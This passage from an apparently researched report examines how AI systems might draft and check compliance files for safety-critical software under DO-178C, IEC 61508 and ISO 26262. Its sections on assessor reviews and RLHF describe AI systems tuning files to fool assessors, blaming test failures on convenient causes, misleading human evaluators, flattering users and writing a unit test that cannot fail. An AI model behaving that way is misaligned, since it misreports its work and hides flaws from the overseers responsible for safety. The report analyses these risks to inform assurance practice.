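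These classes make up a small part of the model. *Using Model-Driven Engineering to Support the Certification of Safety-Critical Systems* (Panesar-Walawege, 2012) has a table defining the model's 56 most important concepts. Only four of them, about 7 per cent, describe the developer's people: agent, individual, organization and competence. Three others, which cover the roles of the product's users, the source of a requirement (which may be a person) and human mistakes, may involve people in other ways. These proportions are approximate because the table is part of a longer glossary.

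*A Model-Driven Engineering Approach to Support the Verification of Compliance to Safety Standards* (Panesar-Walawege, Sabetzadeh and Briand, 2011) defines rules that a program can check automatically. Every project model must contain at least four packages, one of which covers safety management and must identify agents and their competence. Every activity must also have a defined agent. The paper applies the rules to a control system for undersea oil wells. The first check found all four packages missing. Once these were added, the next check found missing agents and missing competence, among other gaps. Under these rules, a design system cannot leave people out of the evidence, but it can comply by using labels that someone supplies.

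The missing entries may be easy to fill in. To test the model's usefulness, Panesar-Walawege and colleagues randomly selected 30 issues that a certification body had raised about a maritime safety monitoring system. They sorted the issues into seven categories, and none of the categories was about roles or competence. The two largest categories, with seven issues each, were unclear boundaries between parts of the system and problems with the argument. This is weak evidence that personnel records rarely cause trouble, since all 30 issues came from one system. The model was also based on the 1998 edition of IEC 61508, which had weaker requirements on competence.

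### Organization and failures in Windows Vista

Standards committees ask about roles and responsibilities because they expect the way people organize their work to affect the software. *The Influence of Organizational Structure on Software Quality* (Nagappan, Murphy and Basili, 2008) tested that assumption on Microsoft's Windows Vista. The study examined 3,404 binaries, the compiled components of the operating system, which together contained more than 50 million lines of code written by several thousand engineers.

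They described the organization behind each component with eight measures, which they illustrated with an invented company of 100 people:

| Measure for one component | Value in the example |
|---|---|
| Engineers who edited it and still work for the company | 32 |
| Engineers who edited it and have left | 0 |
| Edits | 250 |
| Level of the lowest manager whose team made more than 75 per cent of the edits | Two levels below the head of a division |
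| That manager's team as a share of the division | 7 of 30 people |
| Share of edits made by the division that owns the component | 200 of 250 |
| Share of the component's engineers who belong to that manager's team | 5 of 32 |
| Divisions that made more than 10 per cent of the edits | 2 |

The measures reflect familiar ideas about teamwork. If *n* engineers work on a component, n(n − 1)/2 pairs might need to talk to each other, or 496 pairs for 32 engineers. Engineers who leave take their knowledge of the design with them. When one small team does most of the work, it is clearer who should decide about a risky change.

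Nagappan and colleagues then used the measures to predict which components would be failure-prone, meaning that they had more than a threshold number of failures in the six months after release. They fitted a statistical model to two thirds of the components, tested it on the rest, and repeated this with 50 random splits. On average, 87 per cent of the components that the model flagged were failure-prone (its precision), and it flagged 84 per cent of all the failure-prone components (its recall). They also compared it with models built from more familiar measurements:

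| Basis of the prediction | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Organizational structure | 86.2% | 84.0% |
| Amount and frequency of code changes | 78.6% | 79.9% |
| Code complexity | 79.3% | 66.0% |
| Dependencies between components | 74.4% | 69.9% |
| Test coverage | 83.8% | 54.4% |
| Bugs found before release | 73.8% | 62.9% |

The organizational model did best on both counts. Its advantage over test coverage was almost entirely in recall, because the coverage model missed nearly half the failure-prone components. The Windows engineers did not know about the study, so they could not have changed their behaviour to influence it.

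The comparison slightly overstates what organizational structure contributes. One of the eight organizational measures, the number of edits, also appears in the model based on code changes. The organizational model also had more measures than the model based on earlier bugs, which had only one. The number of measures can't explain the whole difference, though, since the complexity model used up to 19 and did worse.

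The study also cannot show that the organization caused the failures. A component's difficulty may both attract more engineers from more divisions and make it fail more often, and reassigning it to a single team would then not make it reliable. The data came from one product at one very large company, and that product, Windows, is not safety-critical software. Nagappan and colleagues tried the method on smaller data sets and concluded that a team of 30 engineers with three levels of management should be large enough for it, but they had not yet repeated the study at another company.

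The results support some of the standards' requirements more than others. They give a reason to record who is responsible for each component and how many teams change it, but none of the eight measures covers training, qualifications, safety culture or whether a company has appointed a safety manager. Components carried over from an earlier version of Windows had an average of 31 engineers each, only two of whom had worked on the same component for Windows Server 2003. But the study did not use experience in its prediction, so the results neither support nor undermine the case for competence records.

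The measures that did predict failures require little knowledge about people. Microsoft's version control system recorded the edits, and its personnel database supplied the reporting lines. From these, a program could calculate all eight measures while identifying each engineer by an arbitrary number. Without the personnel database, a system would have to work out the teams from other evidence, such as patterns in the code.

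## Writing for the assessor

Someone outside the development team has to decide whether the compliance file is good enough. In aviation, the authority reaches that decision gradually, through contact that may last for years. IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 rely mainly on a functional safety assessment.

### From the certification plan to the closing summary

An aviation applicant first gives the certification authority a Plan for Software Aspects of Certification, which explains how the applicant intends to satisfy DO-178C. Getting the authority to agree to this plan is an objective at Levels A to D. If the authority objects to a proposed method at this stage, the applicant can still change it with little rework.

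EASA's *Software Aspects of Certification* (2011), a proposed memorandum written for DO-178B, describes four later reviews, which engineers call "stages of involvement":

| Review | Timing | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | When most plans are complete and the company has reviewed them | Plans, safety objectives, tools, quality assurance |
| Development | When at least 75 per cent of the requirements, design and code are complete and reviewed | Links to system requirements; whether design and code follow the project's own rules |
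| Verification | When at least 75 per cent of the verification and test data are complete and reviewed | How well the tests cover the requirements; problem reports |
| Final | After the final build and all verification, at least a month before the final review of the whole system | Test coverage, open problems, closing summary |

The applicant sends the reviewers the plans at least ten working days in advance, and later sends the closing summary and the configuration index with the same notice. EASA's current guidance requires the applicant to submit the items named in section 9.3 of DO-178C, which are the certification plan, the configuration index and the closing summary.

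Four reviews are typical at Levels A and B, but some manufacturers have fewer or none. DO-178C does not specify how closely an authority should be involved, according to the scope text reproduced by the standards catalogue GlobalSpec. Under the FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2018), the number of reviews depends on the software level, the novelty of the design and methods, the applicant's experience with DO-178C, and the experience of the delegates available to help. An earlier change to the same order, the FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2017), removed part of the chapter on reviews to allow more flexibility. Identical files from different companies can therefore receive different amounts of scrutiny.

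### What reviewers sample and ask

Reviewers read only part of the file. Both EASA and the FAA describe sampling as the primary means of assessing compliance. A reviewer might follow one system requirement through the software requirements, design and code to a test result, then examine the test coverage of several modules and a selection of quality assurance and configuration management records.

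Suppose 1 per cent of a project's 10,000 trace links are wrong. A reviewer who checks 50 links at random has about a 40 per cent chance of finding at least one error (1 − 0.99⁵⁰), and one who checks 300 has about a 95 per cent chance. These figures hold only if the sample is random. If the writer can predict which links the reviewer will open, it can perfect those and leave the others alone. The reviewer can prevent this by using a random number generator to choose the links.

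Reviewers also interview staff and watch them work. Under EASA's memorandum, the authority should ask for the responsible managers, developers, verifiers, configuration managers and quality assurance staff to be available for questions. According to the ISA Working Group's guidance, assessors check what people tell them against observations, measurements and records, and investigate any sign of a problem. A design system can write the file, but the engineers still have to show that they understand it and followed the plans.

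EASA separates findings, which are failures to show compliance with an objective, from observations, which are possible improvements. The applicant normally has to correct a finding before approval but may ignore an observation. For each unsatisfied objective, the reviewers record what the applicant did and why it was not enough. The applicant then drafts the review report, and the authority's representative checks and agrees to it. An AI system that does the applicant's design work might therefore also write the report on the review of that work.

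### The functional safety assessment

The 61508 Association's *Functional Safety Assessments* (2019) explains how the functional safety assessment differs from the other checks in IEC 61508. An audit checks whether people follow suitable procedures effectively. Validation shows that the finished system meets its safety requirements. The assessor uses the results of both, but also considers whether the requirements themselves are complete, consistent and sufficient for the intended level of safety.

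The Association wrote its guidance mainly for IEC 61511, the process industry's version of the standard, which divides the assessment into five stages. The first covers the hazard analysis and safety requirements, the second the design, and the third the installed system before it goes into use. The fourth takes place once the plant is operating, and the fifth when somebody changes it. At the end, the assessors recommend acceptance, qualified acceptance or rejection. Part 2 of ISO 26262 has nearly the same choices, with conditional acceptance in place of qualified acceptance.

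The 61508 Association notes that the result of an assessment depends on the assessor's awareness and technical competence. The assessor's judgement therefore has a larger formal role than it does under DO-178C, where a finding must cite an objective that the applicant has not shown to be satisfied.

### Two possible aims for a design system

A developer could give a design system the aim of meeting the stated objectives or the aim of getting the file accepted. To meet the objectives, the system needs the standard, the project's plans and the software. It can then check whether every requirement has a test, whether the code complies with the requirements and whether the records agree with each other. Getting the file accepted also depends on what the assessor will notice, believe and overlook, so a system with that aim does better if it can predict the assessor, which requires grade 4 knowledge.

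The aims lead to different behaviour when test results are unfavourable. The fire alarm software used earlier to illustrate traceability must show an alarm less than one second after the sensor detects a fire. Suppose it takes 1.1 seconds in three of 1,000 test runs. The clock in the test equipment may be faulty, or the sensor driver may miss its deadline when the processor is busy. An AI system trying to meet the objectives would test both explanations and, if it could not tell which was right, leave the problem report open. A system trying to get the file accepted might blame the clock because assessors had accepted that explanation before. If the clock was at fault, both systems might write the same sentence, and the assessor could not tell from it which aim the system had.

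A file is sound, for this purpose, if it meets the objectives and its contents are true. The overall chance of acceptance is then

P(accepted) = P(sound) × P(accepted | sound) + P(flawed) × P(accepted | flawed).

A system can make acceptance more likely by doing better engineering, so that more of its files are sound, or by explaining sound files more clearly. Both are welcome, but it can also make flawed files more convincing, and a reward for acceptance reinforces all three equally.

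The aims cannot be separated completely, because agreement on the certification plan is a DO-178C objective. A system therefore cannot meet every objective unless the authority accepts a plan. But the system can submit an accurate plan and revise it in response to objections, without predicting how the authority will answer.

### How tuning changes the meaning of acceptance

Suppose, with invented figures, that 80 of 100 files are sound and 20 are flawed, and that the assessor accepts every sound file. If the assessor catches 90 per cent of the flawed files, two get through, and 97.6 per cent of the 82 accepted files are sound.

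Now suppose that the design system has tuned its files to this assessor, who catches only half of the flawed ones. The assessor then accepts 90 files, ten of them flawed. The flawed share of accepted files has risen from about one in 41 to one in nine, although the engineering is no worse.

The change looks like progress to the developer because acceptances have risen from 82 to 90. Better engineering could have produced the same increase. If about 89 files were sound and 11 flawed, the original assessor would also accept about 90, and nearly 99 per cent of those would be sound. The developer cannot tell from the acceptance rate alone which of these has happened. This loss of information follows from Kumar and Garrabrant's argument about independent audits.

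### Training on human approval

Developers commonly train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They collect people's judgements of the model's outputs, train a second model to imitate those judgements, and adjust the first model so that the second rates its outputs highly. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such training makes wrong answers harder to spot.

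The experiments used two small models from 2023. One read a passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. 35 evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer. The other model wrote Python programs, and ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to decide whether each one was correct. In the programming task, a simple automatic check replaced human feedback during training. It rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had shown that the students mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

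Training raised the evaluators' approval but hardly improved correctness:

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs judged correct, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, model of judgements on this task | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, model of general chat preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

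The student evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after training, so they were not being lazy. Those programs were harder to read, and some incorrect ones passed every test the students wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled people far less often. This is the closest experimental parallel to the choice between meeting objectives and being accepted.

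Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later found serious faults in the experiment. The training code cut the passages so short that 86 to 88 per cent of the questions became impossible to answer. The model that supplied the reward was not given the passages, so it could reward only arguments that sounded right. When Chandna and colleagues reran the version based on general chat preferences with a newer model and the full text, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, compared with staying at about 50 per cent in the original.

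The critics did not repeat the human evaluation or rerun the programming task, in which the code had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions. They also accepted that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. Their criticism removes most of the support the question-answering results gave to the claim about ordinary RLHF, but it weakens the programming result less.

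The faulty experiment is still informative about certification. A judge who could not see the evidence rewarded plausible arguments, but when the judge and the model could both see it, the model did better by being right. An assessor who reads only a closing summary is like the judge who could not see the evidence, so access to the underlying tests and code should reduce the reward for persuasion.

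More recent studies have examined what persuades or pleases people, mostly without training models on approval. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) compared language models with people who were paid to steer others towards right or wrong answers. The models' odds of success were about 1.5 times the humans' when the answer was right and about 1.6 times when it was wrong, so their skill at persuasion helped false answers at least as much as true ones.

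*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) looked at the tactics behind such results. Models used more flattery, analogies and mathematics than human persuaders did, and acknowledged the other person's view more often, while humans made more false statements. Models defending a true answer used more mathematics and general principles than models defending a false one. An assessor could not rely on that difference, because a system with access to this finding could add mathematics when defending a false answer.

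Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini that differed in their instructions. One was told to put accuracy before agreement, two were told to flatter the user to different degrees, and one had no special instructions. When a simulated user kept disputing the model's answers, the accuracy version was right 81.9 per cent of the time, the uninstructed version 59.6 per cent and the most flattering version 8.7 per cent.

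They then had 200 people discuss policy questions with one of the four versions, and 198 others use one for feedback on emails they had written. Participants found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and less trustworthy than the uninstructed one. The quality of the finished emails did not differ significantly between versions. A developer choosing by these ratings would have rejected the most accurate version, though the flattering versions did not score significantly higher than the uninstructed one. The participants were ordinary users with no duty to look for errors, so assessors might rate the versions differently.

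*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) explores a possible remedy, using simple addition problems. A model judges whether a user's answer is right, given a label for how suggestible its evaluator is. When the answer is wrong, the reward is 1 for saying so and *s* for agreeing, where *s* varies between 0.5 and 1.5 during training. Honesty therefore gets the higher reward when *s* is below 1, and agreement does when *s* is above 1. After training, the model would be used with a label for an evaluator who cannot be swayed. If this works, it will reduce flattery by teaching the model to act on a description of its evaluator, which is the kind of knowledge that Kumar and Garrabrant wanted to keep out.

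### Why a writer needs some knowledge of readers

Writing well for an assessor requires some knowledge of readers. An assessor probably knows DO-178C but not the project's abbreviations, and needs the conclusion of an analysis before its details. A style guide can include such general facts about assessors, and an AI system can apply them as rules without knowing how a particular assessor decides.

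Clear writing should also make flaws easier to find. In the programming experiment, the untrained model's wrong programs had more separate, readable parts, so the students could locate the errors. To test whether rewriting makes flaws easier to find, a developer's engineers can put known faults into several documents, have the design system rewrite the text for readability, and compare how many faults reviewers find in the old and new versions. If reviewers find fewer in the new versions, the rewriting has made the documents more convincing without making them clearer.

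Vague criteria are a stronger reason to want knowledge of assessors, but interpreting those criteria is part of the authority's job. The Explicate '78 reconstruction found that DO-178C often gives no reason why a certain amount of evidence is enough, so a writer may have to guess what the assessor will want. EASA and the FAA both list "timely technical interpretation" among the purposes of their reviews. EASA records unresolved issues in certification review items, and the FAA uses issue papers in a similar way. Once the authority answers in writing, a design system can use the answer just as it uses the standard.

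Asking takes time, and an applicant may not realise that a question needs asking. An engineer with twenty years' experience of an authority often knows which wording will draw an objection, so a system without that experience would probably receive more findings and need more rounds of revision. If the developer changes the wording after each finding without fixing the cause, those rounds can also turn into the outer-loop optimization that Kumar and Garrabrant described.

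### Disagreement between assessors

An AI system might have to learn assessors' practice to comply if assessors consistently agreed on matters the standard leaves open, but if they often disagreed, it would be learning the preferences of individuals. There seems to be no published experiment in which several assessors judged the same compliance file, so the evidence on how much they agree is indirect.

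In the 2011 memorandum, EASA listed the differences between its guidance on DO-178B and the FAA's. They included how closely the authority should be involved, how to handle problems still open at certification, and how to oversee the analyses that classify software changes as major or minor. The FAA had a chapter on inspecting whether the software under test matched its approved design, while EASA left its corresponding section empty. These differences mostly concern how the authorities supervise projects. Both authorities accepted, for example, that source code must comply with its requirements.

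Authorities also write down their practice. Three sections of the memorandum, on subjects such as merging high-level and low-level requirements, correspond to papers by the Certification Authorities Software Team, an international group of specialists from the authorities. In 1998, the FAA issued a guide to standardise software reviews. But in its 2018 order, the FAA still tells staff to supplement the instructions "with good judgment", because no set of instructions can cover every situation.

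The programming experiment provides a rare measurement of how far evaluators agree, although its evaluators were students. Wen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.63 between different people's judgements of the same programs, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship. People's judgements had a correlation of only 0.49 with actual correctness, but 0.59 with the automatic check based on the two easiest tests. Passing that check therefore predicted approval better than being correct did. Assessors have more time, training and evidence than these students, but the figures show that evaluators can share habits that have little to do with whether the work is right.

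This evidence suggests that the text of DO-178C and the authorities' written interpretations mostly determine what its requirements mean, while assessors' practice mainly determines how much evidence is enough. IEC 61508 probably leaves more to practice, because its assessors judge safety as a whole. Both conclusions are tentative, because differences between two authorities' documents are weak evidence of how individual assessors decide.

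When assessors agree and can explain why, someone can write the rule down and give it to the design system. When they disagree, a system trained on their verdicts may learn which arguments each assessor wants to see, which helps to get a file accepted but is irrelevant to safety. The difficult cases are those where experienced assessors agree that something is wrong but cannot state the rule they are applying. A system could learn to anticipate that judgement only from their decisions, and it would then have grade 4 knowledge.

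## How the standards treat an AI system that writes or checks

DO-178C, IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 treat an AI system that helps with development as a software tool, like a compiler or test generator, and have no separate category for an AI author or reviewer. The developer has to show why people can rely on the tool's output. How much evidence this requires depends mainly on whether anyone or anything else checks the output. If not, the developer normally has to qualify the tool.

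### DO-330: three criteria and five levels

DO-330 is the separate document on tools that accompanies DO-178C. Qualification covers a tool's use on one particular airborne system, so a company cannot buy a tool that comes qualified for every project, though many vendors sell reusable packages of evidence. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020) explains when a tool needs qualification. The decision takes four steps:

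1. Check whether the developer uses the tool to show compliance with an objective. If not, the tool needs no qualification.
2. Check whether people or another tool independently verify the output. If they do, the tool needs no qualification.
3. If they do not, decide which of DO-178C's three criteria the tool meets.
4. Combine the criterion with the software level to find the tool qualification level (TQL).

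| Criterion | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: The tool's output is part of the airborne software, so the tool could insert an error | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| 2: The tool automates verification and could miss an error, and the developer also uses its result to reduce or drop other work | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| 3: The tool could miss an error, but the developer uses its result for nothing further | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

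A program that checks source code against the project's coding rules falls under criterion 3 if the developer claims credit only for that check. Criterion 2 would apply if, for example, the team dropped its overflow tests because an analysis program reported that no arithmetic overflow could occur. According to Pothon's *DO-330/ED-215* (2013), criterion 2 is stricter because DO-178C relies on several layers of checking and the developer is removing one of them.

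A TQL-1 tool must meet 76 objectives and a TQL-5 tool only 14. At TQL-5, the developer treats the tool as a black box and needs no evidence of how it was built. At TQL-4, the developer must also describe every function in the tool and give some detail of its architecture.

Most projects use an unqualified compiler because tests of the finished software verify its output. But verifying a tool's output does not earn the same credit as qualifying the tool. Pothon (2015) notes in *Dissimilar tools* that a developer who checks the output of an unqualified code generator must still do all the usual testing, while qualifying the generator may justify skipping some of it.

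### Confidence levels in ISO 26262 and tool classes in IEC 61508

ISO 26262 combines two estimates. Tool impact is TI1 if a fault in the tool could neither introduce an error into the product nor leave one undetected, and TI2 otherwise. Tool error detection describes how likely the project is to prevent or catch such an error by other means. It is TD1 for high confidence, TD2 for medium and TD3 for low or unknown. Together they give the tool confidence level (TCL):

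| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2 | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

A TCL1 tool needs no qualification. For the other two levels, the standard offers four methods: experience from earlier use, evaluation of the tool's development process, validation of the tool, and development of the tool to a safety standard. At ASIL D, it recommends the last two most strongly. Validas, a company that sells tool qualification, warns that TCL1 is not a mark of quality, because it means the project must not trust the tool and has to check everything it produces. Validas adds that this checking can cost more than qualifying the tool.

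IEC 61508 classifies tools by what they could do to the executable code:

- **T1:** The tool's output cannot contribute to the code, directly or indirectly. An example is a text editor.
- **T2:** The tool supports testing or verification, so it could miss a defect but could not create one. An example is a program that measures test coverage.
- **T3:** The tool's output contributes to the code. An example is a compiler.

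T2 and T3 tools need documentation of their behaviour and limits, and the developer must assess how far the project relies on them and how they could fail. For a T3 tool, the developer must also have evidence that the tool conforms to its documentation or, failing that, must control the effects of its faults. A tool's class stays the same whether or not anyone checks its output.

### One language model in two jobs

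Suppose a language model drafts a sensor driver subject to the strictest level of each standard, and engineers then verify every line and test the driver. In a second project, engineers write the driver and the same model is the only reviewer.

| Standard | Model drafts, people verify fully | Model is the only reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| DO-178C with DO-330 | Criterion 1, but no qualification because people verify the output | TQL-5 under criterion 3, or TQL-4 if the team also drops other work |
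| ISO 26262 | TI2 and TD1, so TCL1 and no qualification | TI2 and usually TD3, so TCL3 |
| IEC 61508 | T3, with the engineers' checks controlling the effects of its faults | T2 |

To verify the draft fully under DO-178C, the engineers check the code against its low-level requirements, the architecture and the project's coding rules. They also check whether tests can verify it, whether its trace links are right, and whether it is accurate and consistent, including in its timing and memory use.

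Surprisingly, the table can place the reviewer at the lowest of the five tool qualification levels, even for Level A software, because the reviewer cannot add a fault and the tests remain as another check. IEC 61508 also places lighter requirements on the reviewer than on the drafting model. ISO 26262 is stricter if nothing else would catch what the reviewer misses, though good tests later in the project could justify TD2.

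The exemption for verified output is of little use to a model that reviews code. A person can verify drafted code by reading and testing it, but can verify a report that the code has no faults only by repeating the review. If the same model writes the code and provides its only review, the review is not independent of the tool. The model is then a criterion 1 tool with unverified output, which requires qualification to TQL-1 for Level A software.

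None of these classifications requires the AI system to know anything about people. But the ISO 26262 estimate of error detection depends partly on how carefully the engineers will check the model's drafts. An AI system that made this estimate itself would need at least grade 3 knowledge, such as how many faults each reviewer had found in earlier work. If a manager makes the estimate, the system can copy it.

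### Why a language model is hard to qualify

Practitioners doubt that anyone can qualify a large language model today. In the presentation *AI-Based Tooling*, Charrier (2026), an engineer at the software company Wind River, argued that probabilistic output fits badly with a process built on predictability, and that a person must stay in the loop until the qualification standard changes. Seres (2025), in *Safety-Critical Software Process Assurance using LLMs*, called DO-330 qualification of language models currently infeasible. Seres works for Astra Labs, which is developing a product that has people review AI output, so the company benefits if this is true.

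Random variation is probably a smaller problem than repeated mistakes. According to the Forum for Aeronautical Software, even for a TQL-5 tool, the applicant may have to explain in the certification plan how they ensure that the tool is deterministic. A developer can make a model return the same text for the same input by fixing its weights, software, hardware and settings, but the model can still make the same mistake every time.

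It is harder to state what the tool must do and to show that it does so. For a reviewing model, the requirement might be "report every line of code that does not comply with its low-level requirement". As with failure-free test runs, if the model catches 299 faults in a row, a developer can claim with 95 per cent confidence that it misses fewer than one in a hundred (0.99²⁹⁹ is about 0.05). This test is feasible, but the result applies only to faults like those in the sample. DO-330's objectives also cover compliance with the requirement, and a model with a known miss rate does not comply with "every line".

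The Forum for Aeronautical Software adds that, for TQL-1 to TQL-4, the tools used to build a tool must also be qualified if nobody verifies their output. For a language model, this could include the programs that selected its training data and adjusted its weights.

Developers can avoid much of this by qualifying a simpler program that checks the model's output. Pothon describes a similar arrangement for conventional code generators. An unqualified generator produces the code, and a second generator and a comparison program, qualified together, check it. At Level A, the first generator would need TQL-1 if nobody checked its output, but here it needs no qualification and the checking tools need only TQL-5. This is Pothon's own view; the Forum could not agree on a paper about the subject.

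The arrangement works only if the tools are unlikely to make the same error. DO-330 suggests separate developers or a different technical approach, and Pothon adds that the tools must not share components such as code libraries. A second language model would be a poor checker because language models often make the same mistakes, as the studies of independence found.

A mathematical proof may be a better basis for the check. In *Formal Methods Tool Qualification*, a study for NASA, Wagner, Cofer and colleagues (2017) investigated having a verification tool produce a proof certificate, a record of its reasoning that a separate program can check. The developer would then qualify the certificate checker instead of the far more complex tool. A design system could produce such certificates without knowing anything about people, but they cover only properties that someone has stated formally, and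 people would still have to judge whether those are the right ones.

### The regulators' position in 2026

EASA (2026) made the most recent statement, in a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities held from 7 to 11 September. EASA wrote that AI tools used by approved organisations "may not require qualification" if their outputs are "fully and independently verified". If an organisation relies on an output in a safety-related activity without such verification, it should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

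This is close to the rule in DO-178C, but it applies to all approved organisations, including operators and maintenance companies as well as designers. The discussion paper creates no new rule. In June 2026, EASA also published the third issue of its AI concept paper for comment, mainly to extend the guidance to more AI techniques and higher levels of automation.

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* contains the principle "Treat AI as a tool, not a human." The FAA is concerned that describing AI as a person makes it unclear who is responsible for safety. It holds that an AI system is not accountable for anything and that its designer and maintainer are, unless the law assigns the responsibility elsewhere. The roadmap deals mainly with AI on board aircraft, but the reasoning applies equally to a development tool, because nobody can hold a program accountable for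 a review it performs.

ISO and IEC are still writing more specific guidance, the ISO/IEC 22440 series. Its scope includes the use of AI to design, develop and verify safety-related functions, according to BSI, the British standards body. *AI-based Tooling*, a presentation from the ELISA project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, lists an appendix in the draft for classifying and qualifying AI tools. The comment period on the committee draft of Part 3, which contains examples, closed on 11 April 2026.

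The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces ISO/IEC TR 5469, the report that the series will replace. The report sorts AI by how developers use it and by how far existing methods can establish its safety. AI used only during development falls into usage level B1 or B2. Validas interprets B1 as covering tools that influence code or tests that enter the product, and B2 as covering tools that only assist engineers.

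The report states that no adequate methods were known, at either usage level, for AI in the hardest technology class. A large language model probably belongs in that class because nobody can fully analyse its learned parameters. Read strictly, the report therefore offers no approved method even for a drafting aid, while ISO 26262 would allow a drafting aid if people check its output thoroughly. The report is informative and does not override ISO 26262, but the new series will need to resolve the conflict.

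The aviation guideline ED-324/ARP6983 covers machine learning inside the product. Its planned publication date has slipped from December 2025 to June 2026, and then to the end of 2026.

### What the file must say about the AI system

Developers must record their use of a tool even when they do not need to qualify it. Under IEC 61508, the configuration records for each baseline must identify every T2 or T3 tool and its version, the items the team used it for, and the options and scripts chosen for each item. ISO 26262 requires a record of the tool's name, version, configuration, purpose and working environment, as well as its known malfunctions and ways to avoid them. Under DO-178C, one of the two configuration indexes lists the development tools, and the certification plan explains which ones need qualification and why.

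Seres argued that aviation projects should also mark every item a language model produced and track whether anyone has reviewed it. Otherwise an unreviewed draft could enter the project looking like an engineer's finished work, and the developer could no longer show that people had verified all the model's output.

A wrapper can make most of these entries. It is an ordinary program that sends the input to the model, receives the output and keeps a log.

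| Entry | Who or what can supply it |
|---|---|
| Tool name and version | The wrapper, or the engineer who installed the model |
| Settings, instructions and versions of the input documents | The wrapper |
| Items produced | The wrapper, with a checksum of each output |
| Known limits | The model's documentation and the developer's own tests |
| Review status | The review tool |

The model does not have to describe itself for any of these entries, or even have information that it is an AI system. The wrapper is also the more reliable source, because a language model's answer to a question about its version comes from its training text and instructions and may name an older model. A developer who has a copy of the weights can identify the exact version by a checksum. If the model runs on a vendor's computers, the developer has to trust the vendor's version label and needs an assurance that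 the vendor will not change the model without changing the label.

### Where self-knowledge could enter

An AI system would need some information about itself to report how likely its own work is to be wrong. Such reports are useful only if they are calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 90 per cent of the statements given 90 per cent confidence are true.

The evidence on calibration is mixed and comes from older models. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) found that large models could be well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but that models trained to predict whether they knew an answer had trouble with calibration on new kinds of task. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4's confidence matched its accuracy closely after initial training, but less closely after later training with human feedback.

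Even perfectly calibrated confidence scores would not replace verification. If a model gave each of 200 items 95 per cent confidence, about ten would be wrong, and the scores would not show which. Reviewers could still use the scores to decide what to examine most closely. They can also get similar information without relying on the model's own scores, for example by running it ten times and looking for places where the drafts differ.

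Whether a model needs knowledge of people to give a confidence score also depends on what the score predicts. It needs none to estimate the probability that code will pass its tests, which concerns the code and the model's skill, but it needs grade 4 knowledge to estimate the probability that a reviewer will find a fault, because that also depends on the reviewer. If a developer trains the score on reviewers' decisions, the model may learn to predict the reviewers even though the score appears to be a self-assessment.

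Suppose an engineer files a problem report after finding that the model has treated a maximum interval as an average. Engineers can use the wrapper's log to find and check every other item that the same version produced from a timing requirement. They can also rerun the model with different wording to find the cause. If the model explained its own mistake, the explanation would be another output for them to verify.

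### When people only approve

The exemption from qualification depends on people verifying the output. If they approve it without verifying it, the tool needs qualification, even if every record carries a reviewer's name. EASA makes a related point about AI systems in operation, that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

Seres gives an example of what a quick approval can miss. A language model wrote a unit test for a function that converts a sensor reading into a temperature. The test compared the function's output with an expected value that it obtained by calling the same function again. The test could never fail, so a reviewer who saw only that it had passed would not have learned whether the conversion was correct.

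Records can reveal some approvals given without a proper review. If an engineer can check 150 lines of code an hour and the model drafts 3,000 lines, a proper review would take about 20 hours, so an approval after one hour should prompt questions. A program can make that comparison from timestamps and line counts without any knowledge of the engineer. A long review may still have been careless, so the number of planted faults reviewers find is better evidence.

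AI drafting also makes the author field harder to fill in. Suppose engineer 4071 instructs the model, reads its draft and accepts it. If the record lists the model as author and 4071 as reviewer, a program that compares the two labels will mark the review as independent. But if 4071 misunderstood the requirement, that misunderstanding may affect both the instructions and the review. To serve the purpose of the independence rule, the developer should list whoever instructed the model as an author, record the model separately as a tool, and have another engineer do the review. At Levels C and D, where people may verify their own work, 4071 could do both.

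The engineer named as author takes responsibility for code that no person wrote or worked out line by line. When the authority's reviewers ask why the driver waits for a second reading, 4071 must understand the design well enough to answer. An engineer who cannot do so has not verified the draft well enough to be named as its author.

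## What language models do when they write compliance documents

An engineer who signs a model's draft has to find its errors, so it matters how often models make errors and what kind they make. Researchers have measured this for trace links, tests, hazard analyses and assurance arguments. There seems to be no published experiment on AI-written plans, competence records or quality assurance records, the documents that depend most on facts about people.

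### Trace links

In *TVR*, Niu, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested language models on links between two levels of automotive requirements. The requirements concerned diagnostic trouble codes, which a car stores when, for example, an expected message doesn't arrive. An upper-level requirement might be that a module must set a code to "Present" if it misses a message for a certain number of cycles. The lower-level requirement would be the same condition written almost as program code. The company that supplied the data spent several weeks a year checking such links by hand.

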